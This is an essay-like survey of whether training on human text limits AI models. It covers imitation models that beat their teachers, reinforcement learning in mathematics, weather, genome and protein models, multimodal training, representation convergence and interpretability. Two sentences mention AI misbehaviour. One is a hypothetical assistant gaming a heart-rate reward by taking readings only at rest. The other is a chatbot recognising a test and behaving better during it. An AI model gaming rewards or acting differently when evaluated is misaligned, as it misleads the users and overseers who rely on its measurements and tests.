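Readers of the post reasonably objected that what a loss function rewards reveals little about what a model will learn. A model can stop improving far below human level even when its loss could still fall a lot. Some superhuman skills, such as factoring, would barely affect the loss because text rarely calls for them. Another commenter noted that brains also predict their sensory input, which is just as open-ended as predicting the internet, yet human ability is still limited. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* uses this comparison to argue that the training task doesn't determine what kind of system results.

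Even a superhuman predictor might not show its ability. If its input is the first half of a weak student's essay, the most accurate continuation is a similarly weak second half. Yudkowsky compares such a model to an actress who can play a character's errors without being prone to them. Getting better work out of the model requires changing how it chooses its output or training it further.

### A chess model that beat its teachers

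The claim that an imitator can't surpass its models is provably true in one setting. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, consider $k$ experts who are equally likely to have answered any given question. A perfect imitator gives each answer as often as the experts do on average, so its expected score $R$ is the average of theirs:

$$R(\bar f)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}R(f_i)\le\max_i R(f_i)$$

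The imitator can never beat the best expert. But developers rarely have a model give each answer as often as it predicts it. They usually lower a setting called the temperature, $\tau$, which favours the likeliest answers:

$$q_\tau(y)=\frac{q(y)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{y'}q(y')^{1/\tau}}$$

Here $q(y)$ is the probability the model gives to answer $y$. Suppose players in some chess position find the one good move 40% of the time and otherwise choose evenly among six bad moves, at 10% each. At a temperature of 1, the model also plays the good move 40% of the time. At 0.5 it does so 73% of the time, and near zero it always does. Lowering the temperature therefore works like taking a majority vote, which fails if the players share a mistake. If they all chose the same tempting bad move the other 60% of the time, a model with a temperature near zero would always play that move.

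Zhang and colleagues tested this by training small models on text records of online games, without giving them the rules or a picture of the board. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1,000, another on games by players rated up to 1,300, and a third on games by players rated up to 1,500. At a temperature close to zero, the first two played at a rating of about 1,500, well above any player in their training data.

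The gains came from a few decisive positions. For the model trained on the weakest players' games, a chess engine estimated the average chance of winning at 37.8% after moves chosen at normal temperature and 40.0% after moves chosen at low temperature, but in some positions the improvement was more than 5 percentage points. One would expect this pattern if weak players mostly play reasonable moves and occasionally blunder in different ways.

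The third model did not surpass its teachers. Zhang and colleagues found that the moves in its training games were less varied. They suggest that a 1,000-rated player resembles a 1,500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1,500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2,000-rated player who makes random errors. They also warn that a model's ability to remove errors is not evidence that it can find solutions beyond any human expert.

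In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe two more ways a model can outdo its sources. They also demonstrated the first way again, using invented facts that no model could have seen. When each of 100 simulated experts was right about only 20% of the facts and wrong at random about the rest, a model trained on their writing answered over 80% of questions correctly.

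Their second way needs no change in temperature, because it doesn't assume that every expert is equally likely to answer every question. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% in the other's. Each scores 60% on a test split equally between the two fields. If each specialist writes nine-tenths of the text in their own field and the other writes the rest, a model that imitates the text perfectly scores $0.9\times90\%+0.1\times30\%$, or 84%, on the same test.

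The remaining way, combining facts from different writers, is closest to research. One writer may know that a compound blocks a certain enzyme, and another that the enzyme drives a disease. A model that connects the two facts can suggest a treatment neither writer thought of. Abreu and colleagues argue that a model will learn to make such connections if that is simpler than memorising every combined fact. The model still depends on people for the individual facts, but nobody needs to have connected them before.

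### What the mathematics of 2026 owes to text

In July 2026, Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* discussed an example, found with Anthropic's model Fable, that disproves a long-standing conjecture in algebra for three or more dimensions. Tao noted that anyone can check the example very quickly but that brute force was highly unlikely to find it. In October, Anthropic published *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, which describes a way to solve a famous logic problem faster than many computer scientists had believed possible. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm with no human input.

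No human text contained these answers, so starting from human writing doesn't cap a system at what people already know. But models like these do more than imitate text. After pretraining on it, they go through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems, receives a score for each attempt, and adjusts to make successful kinds of attempt more likely. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and a prominent critic of language models, points out that a computer can run a program or check a proof, so the system can rate its own work. He no longer counts a model that generates many candidates and selects among them as a pure language model.

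Pretraining on text makes those attempts good enough to learn from. Suppose a proof takes 50 steps, with 100 options at each step and only one that works. Random choices would succeed once in $10^{100}$ attempts, so in practice the model would never receive a reward. If pretraining on mathematical writing raises the chance of choosing each step correctly to 80%, about one attempt in 70,000 succeeds. Reinforcement learning can then build on those successes, and if it raises the chance per step to 95%, about one attempt in 13 succeeds.

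Text also supplied the definitions, known theorems and conjectures, along with methods from distant fields that a model can combine in the ways Abreu and colleagues describe. Reinforcement learning supplied a standard of success that doesn't depend on what people would have written. We can't tell from the finished results how much each contributed without comparing them with those of a model that had the same reinforcement learning but no text. AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess from the rules alone, but most chess positions have only a few dozen legal moves, and every game ends with a clear result.

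A proof checker was enough to take models past what anyone had written, without data from a physical process. So even if pure imitation of human writing does limit capability, models don't need physical data to exceed that limit in mathematics.

### What measurements add to human theory

Physical data can also take a model beyond human knowledge. The best AI weather models now beat most forecasts from physics codes that specialists spent decades improving. ObsCast, which used no physics-model output, generally beat the physics codes on short forecasts near the surface. The measurements must therefore contain useful patterns that nobody had managed to write into a formula. LeCun expects many more such models for things like piles of sand, whose behaviour nobody can derive from the underlying equations.

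Weather models trained on physical data have learned better approximations of small-scale processes than the ones people wrote, but they haven't overturned the laws of motion for air. They are also limited by noise, chaos and events missing from the record. And they are narrow. A weather model outputs only weather, so it can't be used to explain why a bridge collapsed, or even why it made a particular forecast. LeCun similarly describes the protein models that work well as "really specialized".

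A recording has another weakness if nobody intervened in what it shows. Suppose a thermostat keeps a house at 20°C, and each kilowatt of heating keeps the house another 5 degrees warmer than the air outside. The heating runs at 2 kilowatts when it is 10°C outside, at 4 when it is 0°C and at 6 when it is −10°C. The log always shows an indoor temperature of 20°C, so a model can be perfectly accurate by predicting 20°C every time, which implies that the heating makes no difference. But if someone turns the heating down to 2 kilowatts when it is 0°C outside, the house will cool to 10°C.

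Statisticians write the difference as

$$P(T\mid h=2)\ne P(T\mid \text{do}(h=2))$$

where $T$ is the indoor temperature and $h$ the heating power. The left side describes the times when the heating happened to be at 2 kilowatts. The right side describes what follows when someone sets it there. More data of the same kind won't help, even with the outdoor temperature included, because the thermostat always changes the heating in step with it. A single power cut in the log would help a great deal.

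LeCun defines a world model as one that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the resulting state, which a machine needs to do in order to plan (quoted in Brown University, 2026). He concedes that passive observation sometimes comes close to producing such a model. Astronomers can't move the planets, yet they have models that are "kind of causal", which became much simpler once they put the Sun at the centre.

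Human writing has an unexpected advantage over sensor logs because it is full of reports of actions and their results, such as what happened when people turned the heating off, changed a recipe or gave patients a drug. A sensor log contains this information only if someone took an action and the log includes it.

### Levine on why text models became general first

Sergey Levine, a robotics researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-founder of the company Physical Intelligence, offered an explanation in *Language Models in Plato's Cave* (June 2025) of why language models became general problem solvers and video models did not. Levine (2025) starts from the hope that one simple algorithm accounts for most of what the human mind can learn. Next-token prediction looked like a candidate because it had produced models that could write code and reason about unfamiliar questions.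 The same method should then work at least as well on video, which is abundant and shows the physical world directly. Yet video models trained to predict the next frame learned to make clips, and people still turned to language models for hard problems.

Levine proposes that language models may gain their abilities by observing the human mind instead of the world. On this view, training on text amounts to a very indirect brain scan that yields a crude copy of human thinking. People had already turned their experience into objects, causes and plans before they wrote anything down, so a language model can copy the result without discovering how people got there. A video model has to work all of this out from raw images. Levine's proposal is an alternative to the view that if a simple algorithm reproduces many of the mind's abilities, the mind probably learns in a similar way. That view rests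 on the same reasoning by which scientists tend to trust theories that are both simple and powerful, such as Hooke's law for springs.

Levine compares AI to the prisoners in Plato's cave, who see only shadows on a wall and take them for reality. For AI, the shadows are the traces of human thought on the internet. Levine doubts that AI will become as flexible as people until it can learn from its own experience, as people do.

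Levine gave a more practical reason in Patel's interview *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*. A camera pointed out of a window records clouds, water, cars and pedestrians, and a model could spend enormous effort on the physics of ice particles in the clouds without ever getting to the pedestrians. Text is already filtered, because people write about what matters to them. A robot could filter its data too, since it only needs to notice what affects its task. Levine compared this to studying recordings of tennis, from which someone who knows they will have to play learns far more than someone who simply watches for a year.

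However, Physical Intelligence builds its models on Gemma, an open Google model trained on text and images, and Levine reports that including web data helps the robots handle new situations. The robots therefore start with a good deal of what Levine would call copied human thought.

The image of the cave can also support the opposite conclusion. Yudkowsky cites a remark by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that learning to predict text means learning the causal processes "of which the text is a shadow". Those processes include storms and chemical reactions as well as human thoughts. Researchers at Meta and New York University, whose work The Decoder describes, also think the shadows are of physical objects, but conclude that language models are missing something because they never see the objects. *Position* (Yang, Walker and colleagues, 2024) likewise argues that video holds information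 about the physical world that is hard to put into words. Tying a knot, for example, can be hard to learn from written instructions.

LeCun offers a serious alternative to Levine's explanation of this failure. He worked on video prediction for at least ten years before language models took off, and says that learning from video proved much harder than learning from text. A language model can give a probability to every possible next token because the vocabulary is finite, but nobody knows how to do this usefully for every possible next frame. LeCun proposes predicting a summary that leaves out the unpredictable detail, as V-JEPA does. If the difficulty of assigning probabilities to frames is the real obstacle, video models could become general without copying human thought. V-JEPA's success at noticing vanished objects is encouraging, but it is far from general problem solving, so it is still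 unclear which explanation is right. Video models may also simply need far more computing power than anyone has given them.

### LeCun's count of bytes

Another of LeCun's arguments for learning from the senses is that they deliver so much data. An earlier version appears in Le (2025), *Model Distillation*, and newer ones in The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* and *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models*. All three assume that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours.

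| | Earlier version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Text used to train a large model | $10^{13}$ bytes | $10^{14}$ bytes |
| Signal from the eyes, per second | 20 million bytes | 1 million bytes |
| Four years of vision | about $10^{15}$ bytes | about $10^{14}$ bytes |
| LeCun's comparison | The child has seen 50 times more | The two are about equal |

A person would need about 400,000 years to read the larger amount of text. In both versions of the comparison, LeCun concludes that text alone will never produce human-level intelligence. His conclusion stayed the same even though the child's data advantage fell from fiftyfold to nothing, so it can't have depended on the size of that advantage.

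The strongest objection is that language is already highly compressed, so a byte of text may hold much more knowledge than a byte of vision. An interviewer raised this with LeCun in a conversation that HackerNoon published. According to Le's summary, LeCun answered that video is more redundant and that learning by prediction depends on redundancy. This is partly right, because a perfectly compressed file looks random and no model can learn to predict it. But an hour of footage of a blank wall is extremely redundant and teaches almost nothing. The few measurements available favour text, which had the most epiplexity (structure that a model with limited compute can learn) in Finzi's comparison with images.

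The achievements of blind people are a further difficulty for the argument. Nicholas Saunderson lost his sight to smallpox at about the age of one and became Lucasian Professor of Mathematics at Cambridge in 1711. He missed nearly all the visual data in LeCun's calculation. He could still touch things, move around and act on the world, so his case counts against the importance of visual data but not against the importance of experience.

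### Learning from the results of one's own actions

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, propose that AI systems learn mainly from their own experience. They argue that human data has a ceiling because it can't contain discoveries nobody has made, and that developers have already used most of the best human data. Their example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

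Silver and Sutton want agents that learn continuously over months or years, act on the world through more than conversation, and are rewarded for measured results. A health assistant might learn from a user's heart rate and sleep, and an agent in a materials lab from the strength of the samples it makes. They argue that human ratings can't replace these measurements, because a rater usually judges a proposal before anyone has tried it and will mark down a good idea that looks wrong. They also worry about agents copying human reasoning. An agent that had learned to think from people 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and only a test against the world could have corrected it.

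An agent like this avoids the thermostat problem because it can turn the heating down and see what happens. Passive sensor data doesn't allow this kind of experiment, even in large amounts.

The main difficulty is that experience outside games, mathematics and software is slow to gather. If each of AlphaProof's 100 million proofs had instead been a one-minute task for a robot, a single robot would have needed 190 years, and a thousand robots about ten weeks. A trial of a new drug can take years, and running a thousand trials at once doesn't make any of them faster. Measured rewards can also encourage the wrong behaviour. An assistant rewarded for a low average heart rate could learn to take readings only while the user is resting. Silver and Sutton suggest letting users' feedback adjust which measurements count, which makes the reward depend partly on human judgement again.

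Levine proposes offsetting the cost by putting robots to work early on narrow but useful jobs, where they can also collect experience. Heater (2026), in *Sergey Levine on Why Real-World Data Will Define Physical AI*, still describes the next phase of robotics as depending on collecting the right data and learning from it efficiently. Household chores suit this plan because most mistakes do little harm and are easy to see. A robot that folds a shirt badly can unfold it and try again, whereas a self-driving car can't safely learn from its own crashes.

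## Training on text and physical data together

Like Levine's robots, most general-purpose models now learn from text combined with other data, such as images, audio or video. Mixing might weaken the human-data prior, because recordings can correct writers' errors. Alternatively, it might leave the prior intact and extend it to how the model interprets pictures.

### What each kind of data adds

Developers usually add pictures to a finished language model, which makes it hard to tell what the model learned from them. Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Modeling*, avoided this by training models from scratch at Meta's FAIR laboratory and New York University. The models learned to predict the next token of text and to remove noise that had been added to pictures and video frames. The standard model had 2.3 billion parameters and used 1.5 billion of them for each token.

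The models learned from web text, uncaptioned video, pictures with captions, and video paired with actions. With the last kind, the model might take the view from a robot's camera and a movement written as text, and predict the next view.

One model learned from 520 billion tokens of text alone. Others received the same amount of text plus about 520 billion tokens of other data. Adding uncaptioned video made the model slightly better at predicting new web text. Adding captioned pictures made it worse, and adding a mixture of everything made it slightly worse. On a less familiar collection of text, every model trained on a mixture did worse than the text-only model.

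Tong and colleagues blame the wording of the captions rather than the pictures, because captions that differed more from ordinary web text did more harm. They compared only three sets of captions, but *More Than Seeing* (2026) supports their explanation. It reports that matched training runs with and without the content of the images had nearly the same average scores on 15 text tests.

The models needed captioned pictures to draw pictures on request and to answer questions about images well. Uncaptioned video helped most with navigation. In the navigation test, a model predicted what a robot's camera would show after each possible movement, and a planner used the predictions to reach a place shown in a photograph. A model trained on 50 billion tokens of navigation data and 50 billion of video planned better routes than one trained on 100 billion tokens of navigation data. Raising the share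 of navigation data in a larger mixture above about 1% brought little further improvement, so the models had evidently learned most of what they needed from general data.

Training on text helped the models with images much more than training on images helped them with text. Adding text to a fixed amount of image data consistently improved the images they generated. Tong and colleagues suggest this is because models with better language skills follow written prompts more closely. This can't fully explain the improvement, since *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) reports that text also lowered the loss on images generated without a prompt. The models with more text also trained on more data in total, which may account for some of the gain.

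These results give little reason to expect pictures to weaken the human-data prior. Training on pictures barely affected how well the models predicted text, and the models got better at modelling pictures when they were also trained on text.

### Vision needs more data as models grow

Tong and colleagues also measured how best to divide computing power $C$ between the number of parameters $N$ and the amount of data $D$. At each level of computing power, they trained models of several sizes and estimated which size would give the lowest loss. The best choices followed

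$$N\propto C^{a},\qquad D\propto C^{b}$$

| Network | Data | $a$ | $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Text | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Ordinary | Vision | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Mixture of experts | Text | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Mixture of experts | Vision | 0.36 | 0.64 |

With 100 times the computing power, an ordinary network learning from text should have about 9 times the parameters and be trained on 11 times the data. For vision, it should have only 5.5 times the parameters but 18 times the data, so a single model can't be the right size for both.

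Since $D\propto N^{b/a}$, the ratio of vision data to text data should grow as $N^{0.57}$. Compared with a model with 1 billion parameters, the ratio would be 14 times as high for a model with 100 billion and 51 times as high for one with a trillion. These figures extrapolate far beyond the experiments. If they are right, developers of very large models must either undertrain them on vision or train them on more text than necessary.

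A mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a small part of the network, reduces the problem. Using the exponents for this design, the same calculation gives increases of about 5 and 10 times. When Tong and colleagues let training determine how such a model's capacity was divided, far more of its parts specialised in text than in vision.

### What text alone teaches about pictures

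A mixed model may learn some of what it knows about the visible world from text. In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, an earlier study by several of the same researchers, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) pretrained language models on different selections of text. They then connected each model to the same ready-made vision network and gave it the same training on images. Any consistent difference in how well the models answered questions about images therefore had to come from the text.

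Text that involves reasoning, such as code, mathematics and science, helped most, and the gains continued until it made up about 75% of the total. A little text describing visible things was important, but adding more soon stopped helping. The best mixture in a finer search had about 60% reasoning and 15% visual description. However, average scores in that search ranged only from 30.7% to 32.7%, and every run used the same random seed, so the results don't show how much scores vary by chance.

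Recognising objects and reading text in images depended more on the vision network and on training with pictures. Text therefore seems to teach a model how to reason about a scene once another component has identified what is in it. Han and colleagues also warn that models can answer some questions about pictures from the wording alone.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

A more ambitious explanation is that text and pictures lead models to the same internal description of the world. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they grow and learn more tasks. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of objects. Text and images are the shadows in this hypothesis, and a good enough model can work out from either one the reality that produced them.

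Their mathematical argument starts with an idealised world in which every event produces exactly one picture and one description, with no information lost. A model learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occurred close together in time from random pairs. At its best, it represents each observation as a list of numbers, so that the similarity between two lists equals, up to a constant,

$$K(a,b)=\log_2\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

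Here $P(a,b)$ is the probability that $a$ and $b$ occur together. If 10% of moments include rain, 8% include umbrellas and 4% include both, the ratio is 5 and $K$ is 2.3. These frequencies are the same in the pictures and the descriptions, so both kinds of data lead to the same similarities. For example, Huh and colleagues found that models arranged colours in much the same way whether they learned from words that appear together in text or from colours that appear together in photographs.

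Real data don't meet the conditions of the proof. Huh and colleagues point out that a picture can't express "I believe in the freedom of speech", and that language may not fully describe a solar eclipse. They also expect specialised systems, such as those that predict protein structures, to share less with other models.

To measure agreement between real models, researchers take a set of captioned pictures and give the pictures to an image model and the captions to a language model. For each item $i$, they find the $k$ most similar items according to each model and calculate the overlap:

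$$s_i=\frac{|\mathcal{N}^{\text{image}}_k(i)\cap\mathcal{N}^{\text{text}}_k(i)|}{k}$$

The average of $s_i$ is 1 if the two models always have the same neighbours. Huh and colleagues compared ten neighbours for each of 1,024 items from Wikipedia. Better language models agreed more with image models, but the highest score was only 0.16, which means the models shared an average of 1.6 of the ten neighbours, compared with 0.1 by chance.

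### How much do the models really share?

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue that such a small set of pictures exaggerates the agreement between image and language models. If the set contains only two cars, both models will match one car with the other. Given millions of pictures, the image model may pick a car in the same pose while the language model picks a caption about the same make. For one image model and one language model, the agreement score fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of image models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger sets.

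Agreement on broad categories held up as the set grew. When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten, the score barely changed with the size of the set. Short captions leave out details such as pose, so they also tried longer ones. Agreement improved until the captions reached 100 to 250 words, but it remained well below the agreement between two image models. Another AI model wrote the captions, and it may have left out some details even from the longest ones.

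Chance can also make large models look alike. A 32-layer model and a 24-layer model have 768 pairs of layers to compare, and researchers often report only the best match. Wider layers also raise some similarity scores, even for unrelated models. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for both effects by shuffling the items to see what scores chance alone would produce. Most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but the agreement about which items are neighbours remained. Koepke and colleagues reply that those neighbourhoods were so large that they reflected only broad categories.

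The newest evidence is more favourable. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, looked for the change to a model's internal numbers that most increases its tendency to output a given word. A single rotation, fitted on some words, roughly converted these changes from one model to another for other words too. They took the difference between the changes for "elephant" and "dog" in a model trained only on text, rotated it, and added it to the internal numbers of a model processing a photograph of a dog, which then answered "elephant".

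The method also worked on image classifiers trained without text, though these had learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories that people chose and labelled. The models may therefore be similar partly because both learned how people categorize things. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) finds that what vision and language models share matches human judgements, which is consistent with this explanation.

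Models of molecules and materials provide a test with less human influence. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models, whose inputs were atomic coordinates, protein sequences or molecules written as strings of characters. On familiar materials, the more accurate models had more similar internal descriptions. General language models that received the strings agreed with the coordinate-based models about as well as specialised string models did. On unfamiliar molecules, however, nearly all the models produced similar descriptions that contained little information. Models can therefore agree because they are missing the same information rather than because they are accurate.

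### Shared knowledge and different behaviour

If the hypothesis were fully correct, the choice between text and physical data would matter less for what a model eventually learns, though it might still learn faster from one than the other. The evidence supports the hypothesis for broad categories but not for fine detail.

Even models with identical knowledge could behave differently, because training also determines how they use it. Given the opening of a news report about a flood, a text model predicts what a reporter would write next, including any mistakes. A video model with the same knowledge of floods predicts where the water will go. Models trained on similar data can differ too. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models represent their inputs similarly but differ in the later processing that produces an answer.

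Knowledge can also override what a mixed model sees. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) describes a test in which models counted parts in altered pictures of familiar things, such as a puma with five legs. They were correct only 17% of the time, and about 75% of their answers were the usual number. Newer models may do better, but *CounterCount* (2026) still describes the problem and attributes it to expectations from the language model inside the system. Those expectations could also come from images, since nearly every photograph of a puma shows four legs. In the 2025 test, accuracy rose by 21 percentage points when the researchers removed the background from the altered pictures.

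### Where human expectations enter three designs

Developers combine text and physical data in three main ways. They can train one model on both, connect a language model to a separate scientific model, or build a robot model from the weights of a language model.

Human expectations enter a single model like the one Tong and colleagues trained through the text and captions and through people's choice of what to film. They also enter through the vision network that turns pictures into tokens, because that network had learned from captioned images. Another AI model wrote descriptions of the actions in about 12 million video clips. Some of this is avoidable, since a version that learned from raw pixels predicted text at least as well, though it generated worse images.

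Chen and colleagues compared models that have a separate vision network with models that process pixels directly. They expect the pixel models to catch up first on science questions and charts, and much later on captions and reading text in images. But they trained both kinds to predict only text, so even the pixel models learned only the visual features that helped them predict people's words. The models in *Beyond Language Modeling* also had to predict the images.

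When a language model works with a separate scientific model, the text and the measurements stay separate for longer. A chatbot might send a DNA sequence to a genome model and explain the score that comes back. The chatbot's expectations can't change the score, but they affect which sequence it sends and how it interprets the result. Tests with image tools suggest that this influence is a weakness. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) reports that models may fail to use relevant evidence that a tool reveals in a picture when it conflicts with their expectations. With a genome model, a person can still compare the score with the chatbot's explanation.

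A robot model built from language weights has human expectations from the start, and it usually picks up more of them from recordings of people steering robots. In the MIT doctoral thesis *Video as the Language of Embodied Intelligence*, Chen (2025) argues that language is a poor foundation for robots, because language models with added vision often can't judge distances and words are a clumsy way to describe movement. Chen proposes building robot models on video prediction instead. *Mid-Training Language Models on Raw Video* (2026) proposes continuing to train an existing model on uncaptioned video, as a compromise for language models in general. This adds no new human descriptions, but the model still starts with everything it learned from text.

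## Can people predict how such a model will behave?

Models trained on human text are easier to predict because their users know how people write. Someone who has never studied a language model can often guess how it will answer, but hardly anyone could guess how a genome model will continue a stretch of DNA.

Behavioural predictability is how well an observer can say what a model will output on an unfamiliar input without running the model. It differs from accuracy. A broken weather model that forecasts 15°C everywhere is easy to predict but inaccurate. A chess program can beat everyone with moves nobody expected.

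KL divergence, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the true ones, can also measure how far a person's expectations are from a model's behaviour.

Suppose a chat model is asked for a number from 1 to 10, and it picks 7 nine times in ten and spreads its other answers evenly. An observer who considers all ten numbers equally likely is off by 2.5 bits. Another observer has never used the model but remembers that people favour 7, so gives it a probability of one half and is off by only 0.5 bits.

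### An odd request, a new storm and an artificial gene

The better guess about the number came from knowing the process that the model imitates. People can also predict a model's behavior by knowing how it errs when uncertain and by having tested it. How much each helps depends on the kind of model.

If someone asked a text model for a letter of complaint from a lighthouse to the sea, most readers could predict a formal greeting, some grievances about salt and noise, and a demand at the end, even though few people have written one. They could also guess that the model would choose common options wherever the request left something open. But knowing how people write wouldn't have let anyone predict that Gemma 3 4B would almost always pick 17 from the numbers 1 to 30. Whether a chatbot refuses a request also depends heavily on its developer's later training, so tests predict refusals better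 than knowledge of writers does.

FourCastNet networks trained without strong tropical cyclones forecast that storms stronger than any in their training data would weaken, even in conditions that favoured further strengthening. A meteorologist would have expected these storms to intensify and might have expected the networks to forecast this. But people can use atmospheric science to predict a model's output only where the model has learned that science. Someone who knew how these networks err would have expected them to forecast the track well and underestimate the strength. People learned about these errors by testing the networks and could not have predicted them from meteorology alone.

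A weather model can't recognise a test and behave better during it, as a chatbot might, because weather data contains no information about the people testing the model. However, good results on ordinary storms are still weak evidence of how well it will predict very unusual ones.

To predict what probability a genome model will give a DNA sequence, a person needs to know what natural genomes look like as well as what the molecules do. Evo 2, for example, learned which sequences survived and entered the databases. If an engineer designs a DNA switch unlike any in nature, Evo 2 could give it a low probability even if the switch works in the laboratory and biochemistry can explain why.

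It may be hard to predict how a DNA model will respond to an artificial sequence with no biological function. In *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, Breslow, Mishra and Revsine (2025) tested Evo 2 and language models on puzzles that required inferring an abstract rule from examples. The puzzles were written in DNA letters for Evo 2 and in ordinary symbols for the language models. Such a puzzle might show several short strings, each followed by its reverse, and then a new string to reverse. Both kinds of model improved with the logarithm of the number of examples, so each doubling helped about as much as the one before.

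Researchers had often attributed this ability to special properties of human language. Someone familiar with language models might have guessed that a model of DNA would have it too, though a biologist would have had little reason to expect it. Knowing how one predictor behaves can therefore help people predict how another will behave, even when the two learned from unrelated processes.

### No persona and no stated reasons

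People predict how a chatbot will behave in a long conversation partly from its persona, the consistent character in which it writes. Authors are usually consistent, so a reader expects more sarcasm after two sarcastic paragraphs. A model that predicts text well therefore has to infer what kind of person is writing and continue in the same manner. A text model can also give reasons for its answers, because human writing is full of explanations. Those reasons may not be what produced the answer, but an observer can check them.

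A model trained only to predict physical data offers neither a persona nor explanations, because its data contain neither. Air pressure readings, for example, have no author whose character the model could adopt. The nearest equivalent to a persona is a hidden condition that the model infers, such as which organism a stretch of DNA comes from. Once Evo 2 has enough context to recognise a ciliate's DNA, it changes how it treats the signals that end a gene. Someone who knew it had recognised a ciliate could predict this change, but Evo 2 outputs only probabilities for DNA letters, so researchers have to examine its internal numbers to find out whether it has.

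### Looking inside weather models

The most common tool for this is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal numbers as a sum of a few items from a long list:

$$h\approx b+\sum_{k}z_k d_k$$

Here $h$ is the list of internal numbers at one point in the model, $b$ is a constant, each $d_k$ is a fixed pattern called a feature, and $z_k$ is how active that feature is. Google DeepMind's GraphCast keeps 512 internal numbers at each of 40,962 points around the globe. In one widely used set-up, the autoencoder has 4,096 features, and at most 32 can be active at a point. Researchers then compare the places where a feature is active to look for what they have in common.

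MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, found GraphCast features that matched tropical cyclones, atmospheric rivers (bands of moist air), and daily and seasonal cycles. Two features tracked the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, which is not among GraphCast's inputs or outputs. The model may have inferred the ice from its effect on the weather, but they showed only a correlation.

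Researchers also changed GraphCast's cyclone feature while the model was forecasting Hurricane Ida, turning it up or down by 5, 10 or 50% at every step of a ten-day forecast. The predicted storm strengthened or weakened accordingly. In most cases it kept roughly the same path, and its winds still balanced the pressure differences. With the feature turned up by 50%, however, the storm grew in a way no real storm could. This experiment is much better evidence than a correlation because it shows that the feature affects the forecast.

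GraphCast represents a cyclone with several features rather than one. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, trained five autoencoders on the same layer of the model, differing only in their random starting numbers, and compared their features with 205 real cyclones. In all five autoencoders, information about a storm's position, strength and pressure pattern was spread across several features, though the exact features differed. The best match for position scored between 0.35 and 0.51, where 1 would mean that the feature was active exactly where the cyclones were.

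The match also varied as a storm developed. The leading feature was weak and patchy while Hurricane Dorian was forming in 2019, but its score reached 0.85 once the storm was well organised. Someone using that feature to anticipate GraphCast's forecasts could miss a young storm.

In *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*, Beylich, Tempest and colleagues (2026) turned the internal numbers of GraphCast, Aurora and ArchesWeather back into weather maps after each stage of processing. ArchesWeather took only about a hundredth as much computing power to train as either of the others, but all three models tended to settle the large-scale pattern early and add finer detail later. This is consistent with the idea that different models converge on similar internal descriptions.

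Beylich and colleagues list three things such a model might be doing: interpolating between past situations, implicitly solving the known equations, or using a new description of the physics. Knowing which would help predict its behaviour, because a model that solves the equations should cope with an unprecedented storm, while one that interpolates probably won't. Their maps show the order in which a forecast takes shape, but don't establish which of the three the model is doing.

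### Proteins, genomes and features without names

In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) used sparse autoencoders to extract features from the smallest version of the protein language model ESM-2, which has 8 million parameters. They compared these features with 433 kinds of label in Swiss-Prot, a protein database maintained by experts. In a single layer, up to 2,548 features matched a label well, and together they covered up to 143 kinds, such as binding sites. The model's individual neurons covered only 15. When they shuffled the model's weights, no features matched these biological labels, so the matches reflect something the model learned.

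Such a match doesn't prove that the model relies on the concept. *From conservation scores to language models* gives the same warning about attention patterns, which show how strongly a model connects different positions in a protein. These patterns often link amino acids that touch in the folded protein, but the model might not use those links to make its predictions.

A feature's name may also not accurately describe what it responds to in new data. *Interpreting Evo 2*, by Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, describes a wide range of features that correspond to biological concepts. *LAMBDA* tested an Evo 2 feature associated with prophages, which are viruses whose DNA sits inside a bacterium's genome. The feature responded cleanly to prophages in some genomes, but in others it was noisy or responded to unrelated DNA, so calling it a prophage feature only partly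 predicted its behavior in unfamiliar genomes.

Many features match nothing that people have named. In ESM-2, Swiss-Prot labels accounted for less than 20% of them. Adams et al. (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, suggest that features with no known function may point to unknown mechanisms if they help predict a protein's properties. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* reports that, in small antibody fragments, features linked to heat resistance picked out known stabilising parts and also some amino acids that nobody had identified as stabilising. Experiments could test whether those amino acids do stabilise the fragments.

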